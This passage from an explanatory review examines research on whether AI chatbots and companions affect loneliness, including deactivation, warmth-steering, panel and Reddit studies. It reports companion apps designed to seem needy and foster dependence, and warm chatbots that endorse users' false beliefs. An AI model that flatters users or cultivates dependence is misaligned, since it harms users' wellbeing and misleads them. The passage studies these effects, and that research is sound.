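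Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day, and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It could not detect other assistants used on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report that use. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break.

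The researchers asked the control group to give up AI too, but only for a day, which made it harder for participants to guess what the comparison was. They also hoped this would keep dropout rates similar, but 26% of the control group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. An analysis that reweighted the results to allow for this gave similar estimates.

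The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
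| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations is about one point on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale if the scale's standard deviation is 10. The published p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to −0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. Dolan notes that the researchers designed the study to detect differences of 0.30. They also changed the main analysis from the one they had registered, though the registered method gave similar results.

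In the daily reports, the gap between the groups in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks, as did the gap in the number of social interactions. This would be expected if people needed a few days to go back to asking each other for things. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Seeing a few more people may make someone feel less lonely without making them happier, at least within two weeks.

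### What the break replaced

Participants' own accounts give only modest support for the idea that people went back to asking each other for help. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Only 7.7% mentioned asking people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on a device, which a break from any absorbing app might also have caused.

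In an exploratory mediation analysis, Zhao and colleagues estimated that extra time spent socialising after one week accounted for −0.025 of the later effect on loneliness, while greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for −0.054. Both estimates are uncertain, because the researchers randomised the break and not the socialising, and people who already felt less lonely may have gone out more. But if the larger estimate is right, satisfaction with social interactions mattered more than time spent socialising, and satisfaction can fall even when people spend as much time with others as before.

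Daily time with AI made no difference to how much stopping reduced people's loneliness (0.002). If chatbots displaced other people simply by taking up hours, the heaviest daily users should have gained the most from stopping. Loneliness fell further among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (an additional −0.11 for each standard deviation). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of what they do. Someone who has asked ChatGPT everything for three years may have lost the habit of asking other people, even if each question takes only a minute.

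That explanation is reasonable and would help reconcile this experiment with trials in which newcomers change little after three weeks. But people choose when to open an account, so early adopters may differ in other ways. For example, they may work in jobs where it is easy to find a colleague to ask. Such differences could make a break more sociable for them regardless of their habits.

### Whether people reported what they expected

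The participants knew they had stopped using AI, and no experiment of this kind can hide that. Someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, and so notice and report more conversations. The one-day control makes the purpose less obvious, but it doesn't give both groups the same expectations, because people have little reason to think that one day without AI changed their social life. The two-week group also had a good clue about what the researchers were looking for, because they were asked every day how many people they had seen.

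Some results count against this explanation. If people had generally expected a break to do them good, their reported mood and well-being should have improved too, but they didn't. People also don't reliably report benefits from giving up a technology. In an earlier social media experiment, participants reported similar well-being on the days they abstained and the days they didn't. A narrower expectation, that using AI less means spending more time with people, would still fit the results.

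Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported spending much less time with AI than the control group did (−0.43). Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, however, changes in messages, sessions and minutes did not differ significantly between the groups. The two-week group averaged 68 fewer recorded minutes over the fortnight than before the experiment, but the figures varied too widely to confirm or rule out a real reduction. The records also cover only ChatGPT. The clearest evidence that the break changed people's habits is therefore self-reported, as is the evidence on loneliness.

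If people did go back to using ChatGPT about as much as before, displacement could explain the lasting drop in loneliness only if some of the renewed contact with other people continued, for instance because they had got used to asking a colleague first. The follow-up survey measured loneliness, well-being and AI use, but not how often people saw each other, so it can't show whether this happened. Records of messages and calls from participants' phones, or reports from their friends, would test this better than another questionnaire.

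OpenAI funded participants' compensation through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the results do not favor its product.

### From work assistants to companions

Most of the people in the deactivation experiment were not companion users. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Even if using AI for work displaces human contact, using a companion doesn't necessarily displace more. People tend to ask for practical help during the day, when colleagues and family could have answered, while someone who talks to a companion at midnight may have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

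Stopping would also affect companion users differently. An office worker who loses ChatGPT is inconvenienced but can ask other people for help, which is itself social contact. A widower who loses the companion he talks to every night loses company, and he may well feel lonelier for the first two weeks, even if he would eventually see more of other people. Anyone so attached that they would refuse $40 a week was not eligible for the experiment.

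The large French trial is closer to companion use because Fréget and colleagues asked participants to have personal conversations with AI. This request substantially increased how much they used AI for social and emotional purposes. They became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, their mood became more depressed, and their objective isolation rose. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes objective loneliness in terms of real-life interactions, so the trial tests displacement directly. Its participants also knew what they had been asked to do and could guess why, but selection can't explain the result. The result is also consistent with the deactivation experiment, in which contact with people rose when researchers had participants stop using AI at work and at home. For companion use, the French trial provides the stronger evidence of displacement,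 though it covers only 28 days.

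## The view that repeated use creates dependence

People sometimes keep wanting something after they have stopped enjoying it much. The dependence view holds that this can happen with AI companions, so that regular users come to want to use them more but enjoy them less. If so, repeated use is weak evidence that a companion is good for its users. Dependence could also explain why someone would spend time with a chatbot when they might have enjoyed that time more with friends.

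Some of the dependence may come from how companies design the apps. Smith and colleagues describe companions that unlock new abilities for people who talk to them more often, and others that seem needy, as if they expect a daily visit. They cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. But the respondents answered only once, and they came from social media groups for companion users.

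*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes a way for dependence to develop without a fall in enjoyment. Emotional support from AI is often better than people expect, and it is always available when friends may not be, so one good experience leads to another and users may come to prefer confiding in AI to confiding in people. The more specific idea that wanting can grow without enjoyment comes from research on rats.

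### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge thought so too, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) describes how experiments on rats' facial expressions changed their minds. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more pleasure in it.

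In 1993 Robinson and Berridge turned these findings into a theory of addiction. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, so reminders of the drug trigger stronger and stronger wanting. Liking doesn't grow, though it doesn't have to fall either. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it as much as ever. The wanting can also be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users insisted that two buttons both delivered a placebo, yet they kept choosing the one that gave a tiny dose of cocaine.

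Robinson and Berridge developed incentive-sensitisation theory to explain drug addiction and only later extended it to gambling and other behaviours. They also distinguish wanting from the distress of going without, which was the main motive for addiction in older theories. They object that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended. A questionnaire about chatbots can't test the theory directly, because people can report only the desires they are aware of, but it can test the looser claim that stated enjoyment falls while stated desire rises.

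### Setting a chatbot's warmth

The main test of that claim is a 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, is about relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model made to act warm, personal and invested in the user. Such a model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived experience and gradually tells the user more about "itself".

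The easiest way to make a chatbot warm is to instruct it in words, but it is hard to write an instruction for exactly half as much warmth, and a user may be able to talk the chatbot out of it. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations. Many recognisable traits, such as positive sentiment or a tendency to refuse requests, correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in one of those directions, and researchers can add it to the activations while the model is running:

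steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers add one copy of the vector at λ = +1, which produces the warmest chatbot in the trial. At −1 they subtract a copy, which produces a cold, formal one. At +0.5 they add half a copy, and at 0 they leave the model unchanged.

Kirk and colleagues found the right direction by having language models write thousands of example exchanges, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The underlying model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, stayed the same. In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the chatbot more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and their ratings rose roughly linearly. The coherence of its replies showed no such trend.

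The researchers may have had less control over the chatbot than they wanted. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. Kirk and colleagues checked that their vector could withstand users' requests, but they did so at λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the trial. Some participants with a cold chatbot may have made it friendlier just by asking. That would make the versions more alike, so the trial may understate the effect of warmth.

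### Four weeks of short conversations

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics, such as their health, career or relationships, and the rest to debate UK policy. They also randomised whether the chatbot had a memory, which consisted of summaries of the earlier conversations.

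In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

The study measured liking by asking participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Every Friday they rated their agreement with several statements, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. The table compares the two warm versions (λ above zero) with the two cold ones (λ below zero).

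| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week, faster with warmer versions |
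| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

This broadly fits the looser claim. Warm chatbots lost much of their advantage in enjoyment, while their users grew sadder about stopping and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But enjoyment of the warm chatbots didn't fall very far. Their engagement ratings dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about three points in total, while the cold chatbots' ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging. After twenty sessions, participants still found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones.

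Warm chatbots also improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.9 points more than cold ones did, and this effect shrank over the month as well. Kirk and colleagues detected no gain in psychosocial health, which they measured by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The warm and cold groups differed by −0.02 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and by 0.05 in social health (−0.04 to 0.13). Both intervals exclude a benefit of 0.15 or more, so this null result is much more informative than the one from the three-week Replika trial. However, everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the comparison shows only that warm chatbots were no better for psychosocial health than cold ones.

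People who discussed emotional subjects also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. The reliance questions asked whether participants wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used information from it. People who spent the week debating government policy had less personal advice to act on, so part of this gap may come from the questions. Emotional conversations also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.4 points, which is harder to explain that way.

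A month of emotional conversations also left people in slightly worse emotional health than a month of policy debates (−0.09 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than causing direct harm, because that group ended up in about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, while the policy group ended up in better emotional health. But the comparison with single-session participants was not randomised, and it would be surprising if debating policy with a chatbot improved emotional health.

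Giving the chatbot memory had no significant effect on how much participants enjoyed the conversations. They did notice it, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it did not. Warm versions also seemed to remember more than cold ones, even when neither had memory.

### Saying goodbye

People's reports of their own attachment may not match their behaviour, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. On the last day, the researchers said they were about to shut down the servers and let participants either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. They averaged 66 on separation distress, compared with 36 among those who left immediately.

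Politeness probably explains a good part of the 44%. People say please and thank you to chatbots, and 28% of those in the single-session study said goodbye to a chatbot they had only just met. The test also didn't distinguish warm versions from cold ones overall. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm chatbot, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to curiosity about how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

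### Moderate warmth and the trend towards it

Enjoyment, attachment, intentions to seek companionship and the feeling that the AI was more like a friend than a tool all peaked at half warmth (λ = 0.5). Kirk and colleagues compare the decline at higher warmth to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in the same way. The trial tested only five settings, so it can't locate the peak precisely, but it does show that full warmth had less effect than half.

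Kirk and colleagues point out that this is unlike most addictions, in which larger doses of a drug usually make dependence worse. It also means that a company could get the largest effect without building an extremely affectionate chatbot. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the relationship-seeking behaviour of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale, and the ratings rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the trial's chatbot would be at λ = 0.28. Kirk and colleagues stress that this is near 0.5, the setting with the strongest effects, but it is almost as close to zero.

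They attribute the trend to companies usually training models on people's reactions to single conversations. Warm chatbots' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, so a company that relies on first impressions will overestimate how much warmth its regular users want. Competition for users could produce the same trend even if companies judged those users' preferences correctly.

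Making a chatbot warmer may also change its behavior in other ways. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that the major AI platforms increasingly design their chatbots to be warm, and that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. Steering is a different technique from retraining, but if it has a similar side effect, Kirk's participants were responding partly to agreement, and a warm chatbot that agreed less could be easier to give up.

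### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who become dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each person's own trends in liking and wanting. They sorted participants into four groups by whether each trend rose or fell. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, 19% came to like and want it less, and 13% came to like it more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers call the dependency profile.

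The 23% figure is easy to misread. *When the market asks no price* cites it as direct support for the idea that people become dependent on AI, without comparing the warm and cold versions. Each person's trend in wanting rests on four answers to a single question, and those answers would vary for many reasons, including what kind of week the person had. Even a small change in the right directions put someone in the group. The statistical model also pulls each person's trend towards the average, a standard way to handle noisy data. Since separation distress rose on average, someone who gave the same answer on all four Fridays would probably still count as wanting the AI more.

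Across the four profiles, about 68% of participants had a rising trend in wanting and 43% had a falling trend in liking. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants (68% of 43%) would have had both. The actual figure is lower because people who came to like the AI less also tended to want it less, and for most people liking and wanting still moved together.

The comparison between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because random assignment spreads the noise evenly between them. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28 and a "number needed to harm" of 23. The second figure, which comes from epidemiology, is the number of people who would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for one more person to show the dependency profile. The published results imply that about 21% of people with a cold chatbot showed it, and the rest follows from that:

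odds with a cold chatbot = 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 0.266

odds with a warm chatbot = 0.266 × 1.28 ≈ 0.340

share with a warm chatbot = 0.340 / 1.340 ≈ 25.4%

number needed to harm = 1 / (0.254 − 0.21) ≈ 23

Warmth raised the share from about 21% to about 25%. With around 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 0.3 to 8.5 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from 12 to several hundred. An earlier version of the paper gave that number as 20, and as 12 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, compared with those who had neither.

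"Harm" is also a strong word for this outcome, because people could be counted without suffering any harm. Warm chatbots lowered the average trend in liking and slightly raised the average trend in wanting, so some extra people would have met the cutoff even if everyone had changed by the same small amount. The increase in people counted therefore doesn't show that a small group became dependent while everyone else was unaffected. In the earlier version, which also compared the size of people's trends, the gap between liking and wanting grew faster in the companionship conditions, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. That makes the result less likely to depend on the researchers' choice of cutoff, but it still doesn't identify a dependent minority.

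### Sadness in the last week

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker because separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first three weeks, participants who agreed that they were sad the conversations were "finished this week" faced only a weekend without them, but in the fourth week they faced a permanent ending. They might have been just as attached after one week, and given the same answer if the researchers had told them then that the study was over.

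This casts much more doubt on whether attachment grew over the month than on whether warmth increased it. People with a warm chatbot were sadder at the prospect of losing it, and because assignment was random, the warmth caused the difference. The steeper rise among people with warmer versions was only just significant (p = 0.045), and it too could reflect how they reacted to the ending. It would be better to tell a random quarter of participants at the end of each week that the conversations were over, and compare reactions across the weeks.

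A month of conversations with a warm chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points over a month with a cold one, while a single session with a warm chatbot made no significant difference (0.6 points). The odds of saying goodbye were also about twice as high among people who had a month of conversations as among those who had a single session. But this comparison cannot settle whether repetition matters, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, as they acknowledge. Someone willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks may be more interested in AI to begin with than someone who signs up for one session, and that interest alone could produce more goodbyes.

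It is less clear how this could explain the result for intentions, because the researchers randomised warmth within each study. But the timing of the question could explain it. People in the four-week trial answered on their last day, while the single-session group answered after a month without the chatbot. The effect of a warm chatbot might fade within a month, however many conversations people have had. Asking the four-week group again a month after the trial would show whether it does.

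### Dependence or ordinary attachment

The most important objection to the dependence view is that Kirk and colleagues may have measured ordinary attachment. Being sad when something ends is not usually a sign of a problem. People are sad at the end of a holiday or a good television series, and it would be more worrying if someone felt nothing on parting from a friend.

Psychologists define attachment and problematic use fairly strictly. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a 12-study review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which concluded that the studies fell short of showing either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed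 by separation. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite conflict and real harm. By these definitions, separation distress is one of four signs of attachment, and is not enough on its own to show problematic use.

Yan's comparison of scales showed that researchers often use "dependence" for both. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also found that young adults' own sense of how dependent they were did not match some of the existing measures.

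Kirk and colleagues agree that growing attachment is not a concern in itself, and that excitement naturally fades in long human relationships too. But they argue that in a healthy relationship, attachment deepens because the relationship matures and does the person good. In their trial, people became more attached even though they felt less understood as the weeks went on and their psychosocial health did not improve. Kirk and colleagues think this sets the pattern apart from ordinary attachment.

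That is a reasonable argument, but it relies heavily on the measure of feeling understood. That measure fell by about five points over the month, with cold chatbots as well as warm ones, so some of the decline may reflect people discovering the limits of a 2024 language model. People with a warm chatbot still felt much better understood than those with a cold one. The trial also had no comparison group that spent the four weeks talking to a person. People who had ten-minute conversations with a friendly stranger for a month might also be a little sad to stop and no healthier, but nobody would call them dependent on the stranger.

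Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found addiction, noting that they did not observe the mark of severe dependence, which is pursuing something despite damage to one's health or livelihood. They also note that their participants came from the general population, so the trial provides little evidence about vulnerable users. They suggest that displacement may better describe the risk, because heavy use could crowd out healthier activities even if the conversations did no harm. Their trial is a poor test of this, since the warm and cold groups spent similar amounts of time with their chatbots and neither spent much.

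The trial also did not measure how much people use a companion when the choice is theirs, which is the behaviour that matters most for dependence. Researchers paid participants to have one short conversation each weekday, and participants could not use the chatbot at other times or try to cut down and fail. Stated intentions are a rough substitute for measuring this use. In the three-week Replika trial, most of those who answered the follow-up survey had stopped using the app after the payments ended. A stronger test would randomly assign people to warm or cold chatbots for a month, then keep both available for another six months and record who came back, how often, and whether those who said they wanted to stop did so.

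## Whether chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots

In the three views described so far, the chatbot causes relief, lost contact or growing desire. The selection view is that it causes very little, and that companion users are lonely mainly because they were lonely before they started.

There is a strong case that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. Lonely people have more reason than most to try a companion, and loneliness tends to last, so someone who was lonely when they downloaded an app will probably still be lonely a year later with or without it. People may also start using one when their lives are getting worse, and then become lonelier over the next year even if the chatbot helps them a little. Users who become less lonely may lose interest and leave, so a survey of long-term users would overrepresent people whose loneliness persisted. Any of these could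 link use with loneliness even if chatbots were mildly beneficial, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't.

If chatbot use and loneliness were linked only because lonely people are more likely to use chatbots, loneliness would predict later use, but use would not predict later loneliness. The link would also disappear in a good comparison of the same people at different times, and randomly assigning people to use chatbots would not change how lonely they were.

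### Four surveys in a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tested both directions in a 12-month panel study. The study surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, and 979 completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for instance for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. It also measured social connection more broadly. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially.

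A cross-lagged analysis estimates the usual panel-study equation, in which c links earlier use to later isolation, together with its reverse:

use₂ = a + b × use₁ + d × isolation₁ + error

The coefficient d shows whether isolated people go on to use chatbots more than other people who started with the same level of use. If isolation increased chatbot use but chatbot use had no effect on isolation, d would be positive and c would be zero. If only chatbot use had an effect, c would be positive and d would be zero.

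Folk and Dunn found that people who reported more emotional isolation on the single question used chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more were more isolated at the next survey. On the broader measure, people who felt less connected also used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The results for the two measures may differ because the measures track different things. Folk and Dunn describe the broader one as more stable, and four months may be too short to change it much. The difference could also be due to chance. Even if chatbot use had no effect, testing it on two independent measures would give about a 10% chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution in drawing strong conclusions.

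Hedrih reports that a major life event did not predict an increase in chatbot use. This is evidence against the idea that break-ups and similar upheavals could produce the whole pattern by making people both lonelier and more drawn to chatbots. Participants who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. The surveys asked about events such as moving house, starting a relationship and becoming a parent, so the result is weaker evidence about gradual changes, such as a friendship fading.

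### Comparing people with themselves

A cross-lagged model can mix two different comparisons. Suppose three people report their weekly hours with a chatbot, and researchers measure their loneliness a few months later.

| Person | Hours in spring | Loneliness in summer | Hours in summer | Loneliness in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 32 | 3 | 30 |
| Ben | 5 | 42 | 7 | 40 |
| Cara | 9 | 52 | 11 | 50 |

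Each of the three people was two points less lonely after the season in which they used the chatbot two hours more. Across the three people, though, each extra hour of use in spring goes with 2.5 more points of loneliness in summer, which makes the chatbot look harmful. Because the comparison across people shows who uses chatbots heavily, the change within each person is closer to what someone would want to know before deciding whether to increase their use.

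Adjusting for an earlier loneliness score, as a cross-lagged model does, removes only part of the difference between people, because one score is a noisy measure of how lonely someone usually is. For example, Ben and Cara might both score 46 in spring because he is having a bad month and she is having a good one. By summer they are back near their usual levels, at 42 and 52. Because their spring scores were equal and Cara is the heavier user, the model's estimate of the chatbot's effect would include some of that gap.

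Folk and Dunn found an apparent effect of chatbot use with the single question but not with the broader measure. This might be because a single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, so adjusting for it leaves more of the original difference between people in place. Some of that difference could then look like an effect of chatbot use.

A within-person analysis addresses this problem by estimating each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness from several surveys, then testing whether people who use a chatbot more than usual are later lonelier than usual. Folk and Dunn report in their abstract that "increased" chatbot use predicted "increased" loneliness, which sounds like this kind of comparison. But researchers often use the same words for ordinary cross-lagged results, which are considerably weaker evidence against selection.

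Even a within-person analysis can't rule out causes that change over time, such as losing a job. Surveys four months apart will also miss short-lived effects, like a bad evening with a chatbot making someone lonelier for three days.

Research on problematic internet use raises the same question, though about a different behaviour. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) analysed six surveys of 753 Finnish adults. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, but neither predicted the other after six or twelve months. Each may affect the other quickly and briefly, or something else may raise both at once.

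### Nine versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for 28 days. Participants used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who spent longer with the chatbot were socialising slightly less by the end of the trial.

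The condition people were assigned to in the trial had no significant effect on these outcomes, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

Only the first of these results comes from randomisation. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so the second comes from what is in effect a small panel study inside a trial. Fang made a similar point to a reporter in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, warning against concluding that more use necessarily does harm, because the researchers had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no group without one.

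The randomised result addresses the narrower question of whether the way people talk to a chatbot affects their loneliness. The trial had about 327 people for each of the three ways of talking and adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, so it could probably have detected a difference in loneliness of 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. The choice between text and voice is therefore unlikely to matter much for loneliness over a month of light use. But all nine groups used a chatbot, so comparing them would not have revealed an effect that made everyone equally more or less lonely.

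### The dispute over the heavier users

Two months after the trial appeared, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) criticised it in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. They argue that its findings do not support claims of harm, because lonelier and more vulnerable people probably used the chatbot more to begin with. They are right that nobody randomised how much time people spent with the chatbot, but their objection to the statistical model mostly fails.

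Fang and colleagues predicted people's loneliness at the end of the trial from the time they spent with the chatbot, adjusting for their loneliness at the start. Ophir and colleagues say the researchers should have analysed the change in each person's loneliness instead. They give the example of Jonny, who starts with the highest possible score of 32 on the eight-question loneliness scale, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22. They say that because 22 is still fairly high, the model would associate his heavy use with loneliness even though he became less lonely.

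It wouldn't. The model compares Jonny with other people who started at 32, and the critique itself gives the coefficient for starting loneliness as 0.877. Suppose the average score was 16 both before and after, and ignore chatbot use for a moment. Then the model's prediction for Jonny is:

16 + 0.877 × (32 − 16) ≈ 30

Jonny ended eight points below that. If many heavy users were like him, the model would estimate that heavy use *reduced* loneliness.

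Using change scores would make some difference, though. If g is how many points lonelier people were at the start for each extra unit of chatbot use, the two estimates are related as follows:

effect from change scores = effect from adjustment − (1 − 0.877) × g

If people who used the chatbot for ten more minutes a day had started two points lonelier on a scale from 8 to 32, switching from adjusting for starting loneliness to using change scores would lower the estimated effect of those ten minutes by about a quarter of a point. The better method depends on why the coefficient on starting loneliness is below one. If very lonely people really become less lonely over a month, adjustment is better. If the coefficient is below one only because the questionnaire is noisy, change scores are better, and adjustment slightly exaggerates the harm. Ophir and colleagues therefore have a small point,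 but it differs from the one they make with Jonny.

Neither method solves a more serious problem, which is that people used the chatbot during the same four weeks in which their loneliness was changing. A woman who falls out with her closest friend in the second week may talk to the chatbot more in the third and fourth, and then report being lonelier at the end. Adjusting for her starting score wouldn't account for this, because that score was ordinary, and her change score would wrongly suggest that the chatbot made her lonelier. The same problem arises with someone who was already becoming lonelier when the trial began.

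Ophir and colleagues also think it implausible that participants used the chatbot enough for it to do much harm. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. That argument is reasonable for this trial, but it also means the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for two hours a night. Ophir and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

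It is odd, then, that Ophir and colleagues think the trial's main lesson should be that participants were less lonely on average afterwards. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so this finding is weaker evidence than the result they criticise.

The paper makes a better recommendation for future research, which is to run experiments that randomise how much people use chatbots. The French trial and the study of a two-week break from AI assistants have since done versions of this. Both found that more AI use left people somewhat lonelier, and the tendency of lonely people to use chatbots more can't explain that result.

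### Replika users before and after

Those experiments lasted a month at most. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to follow people for longer by using their existing posts on the discussion site Reddit. They identified active Replika users by looking for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected everything each user had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

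To estimate what would have happened without Replika, the researchers collected posts from three other groups: people who posted in forums about general chatbots, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. They then used propensity score matching, in which a statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their earlier behaviour, including how often they posted, the words they used and how often they seemed lonely or depressed. The researchers sorted people into narrow bands of probability and compared Replika users only with people from the other groups in the same band. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in the general-chatbot and no-AI groups.

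Software classified the language of the posts. The table shows how the Replika users differed from each matched group after the first forum post.

| Language in posts | Compared with general chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with users of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |
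| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |
| Focus on other people | +10% | +13% | +13% |

The alarming percentages for loneliness are increases in something rare. In a second analysis, which compared the groups' changes over time (difference-in-differences), the extra loneliness language was 0.44% to 0.58%. If those are percentages of posts, that is roughly one more lonely post in every 200.

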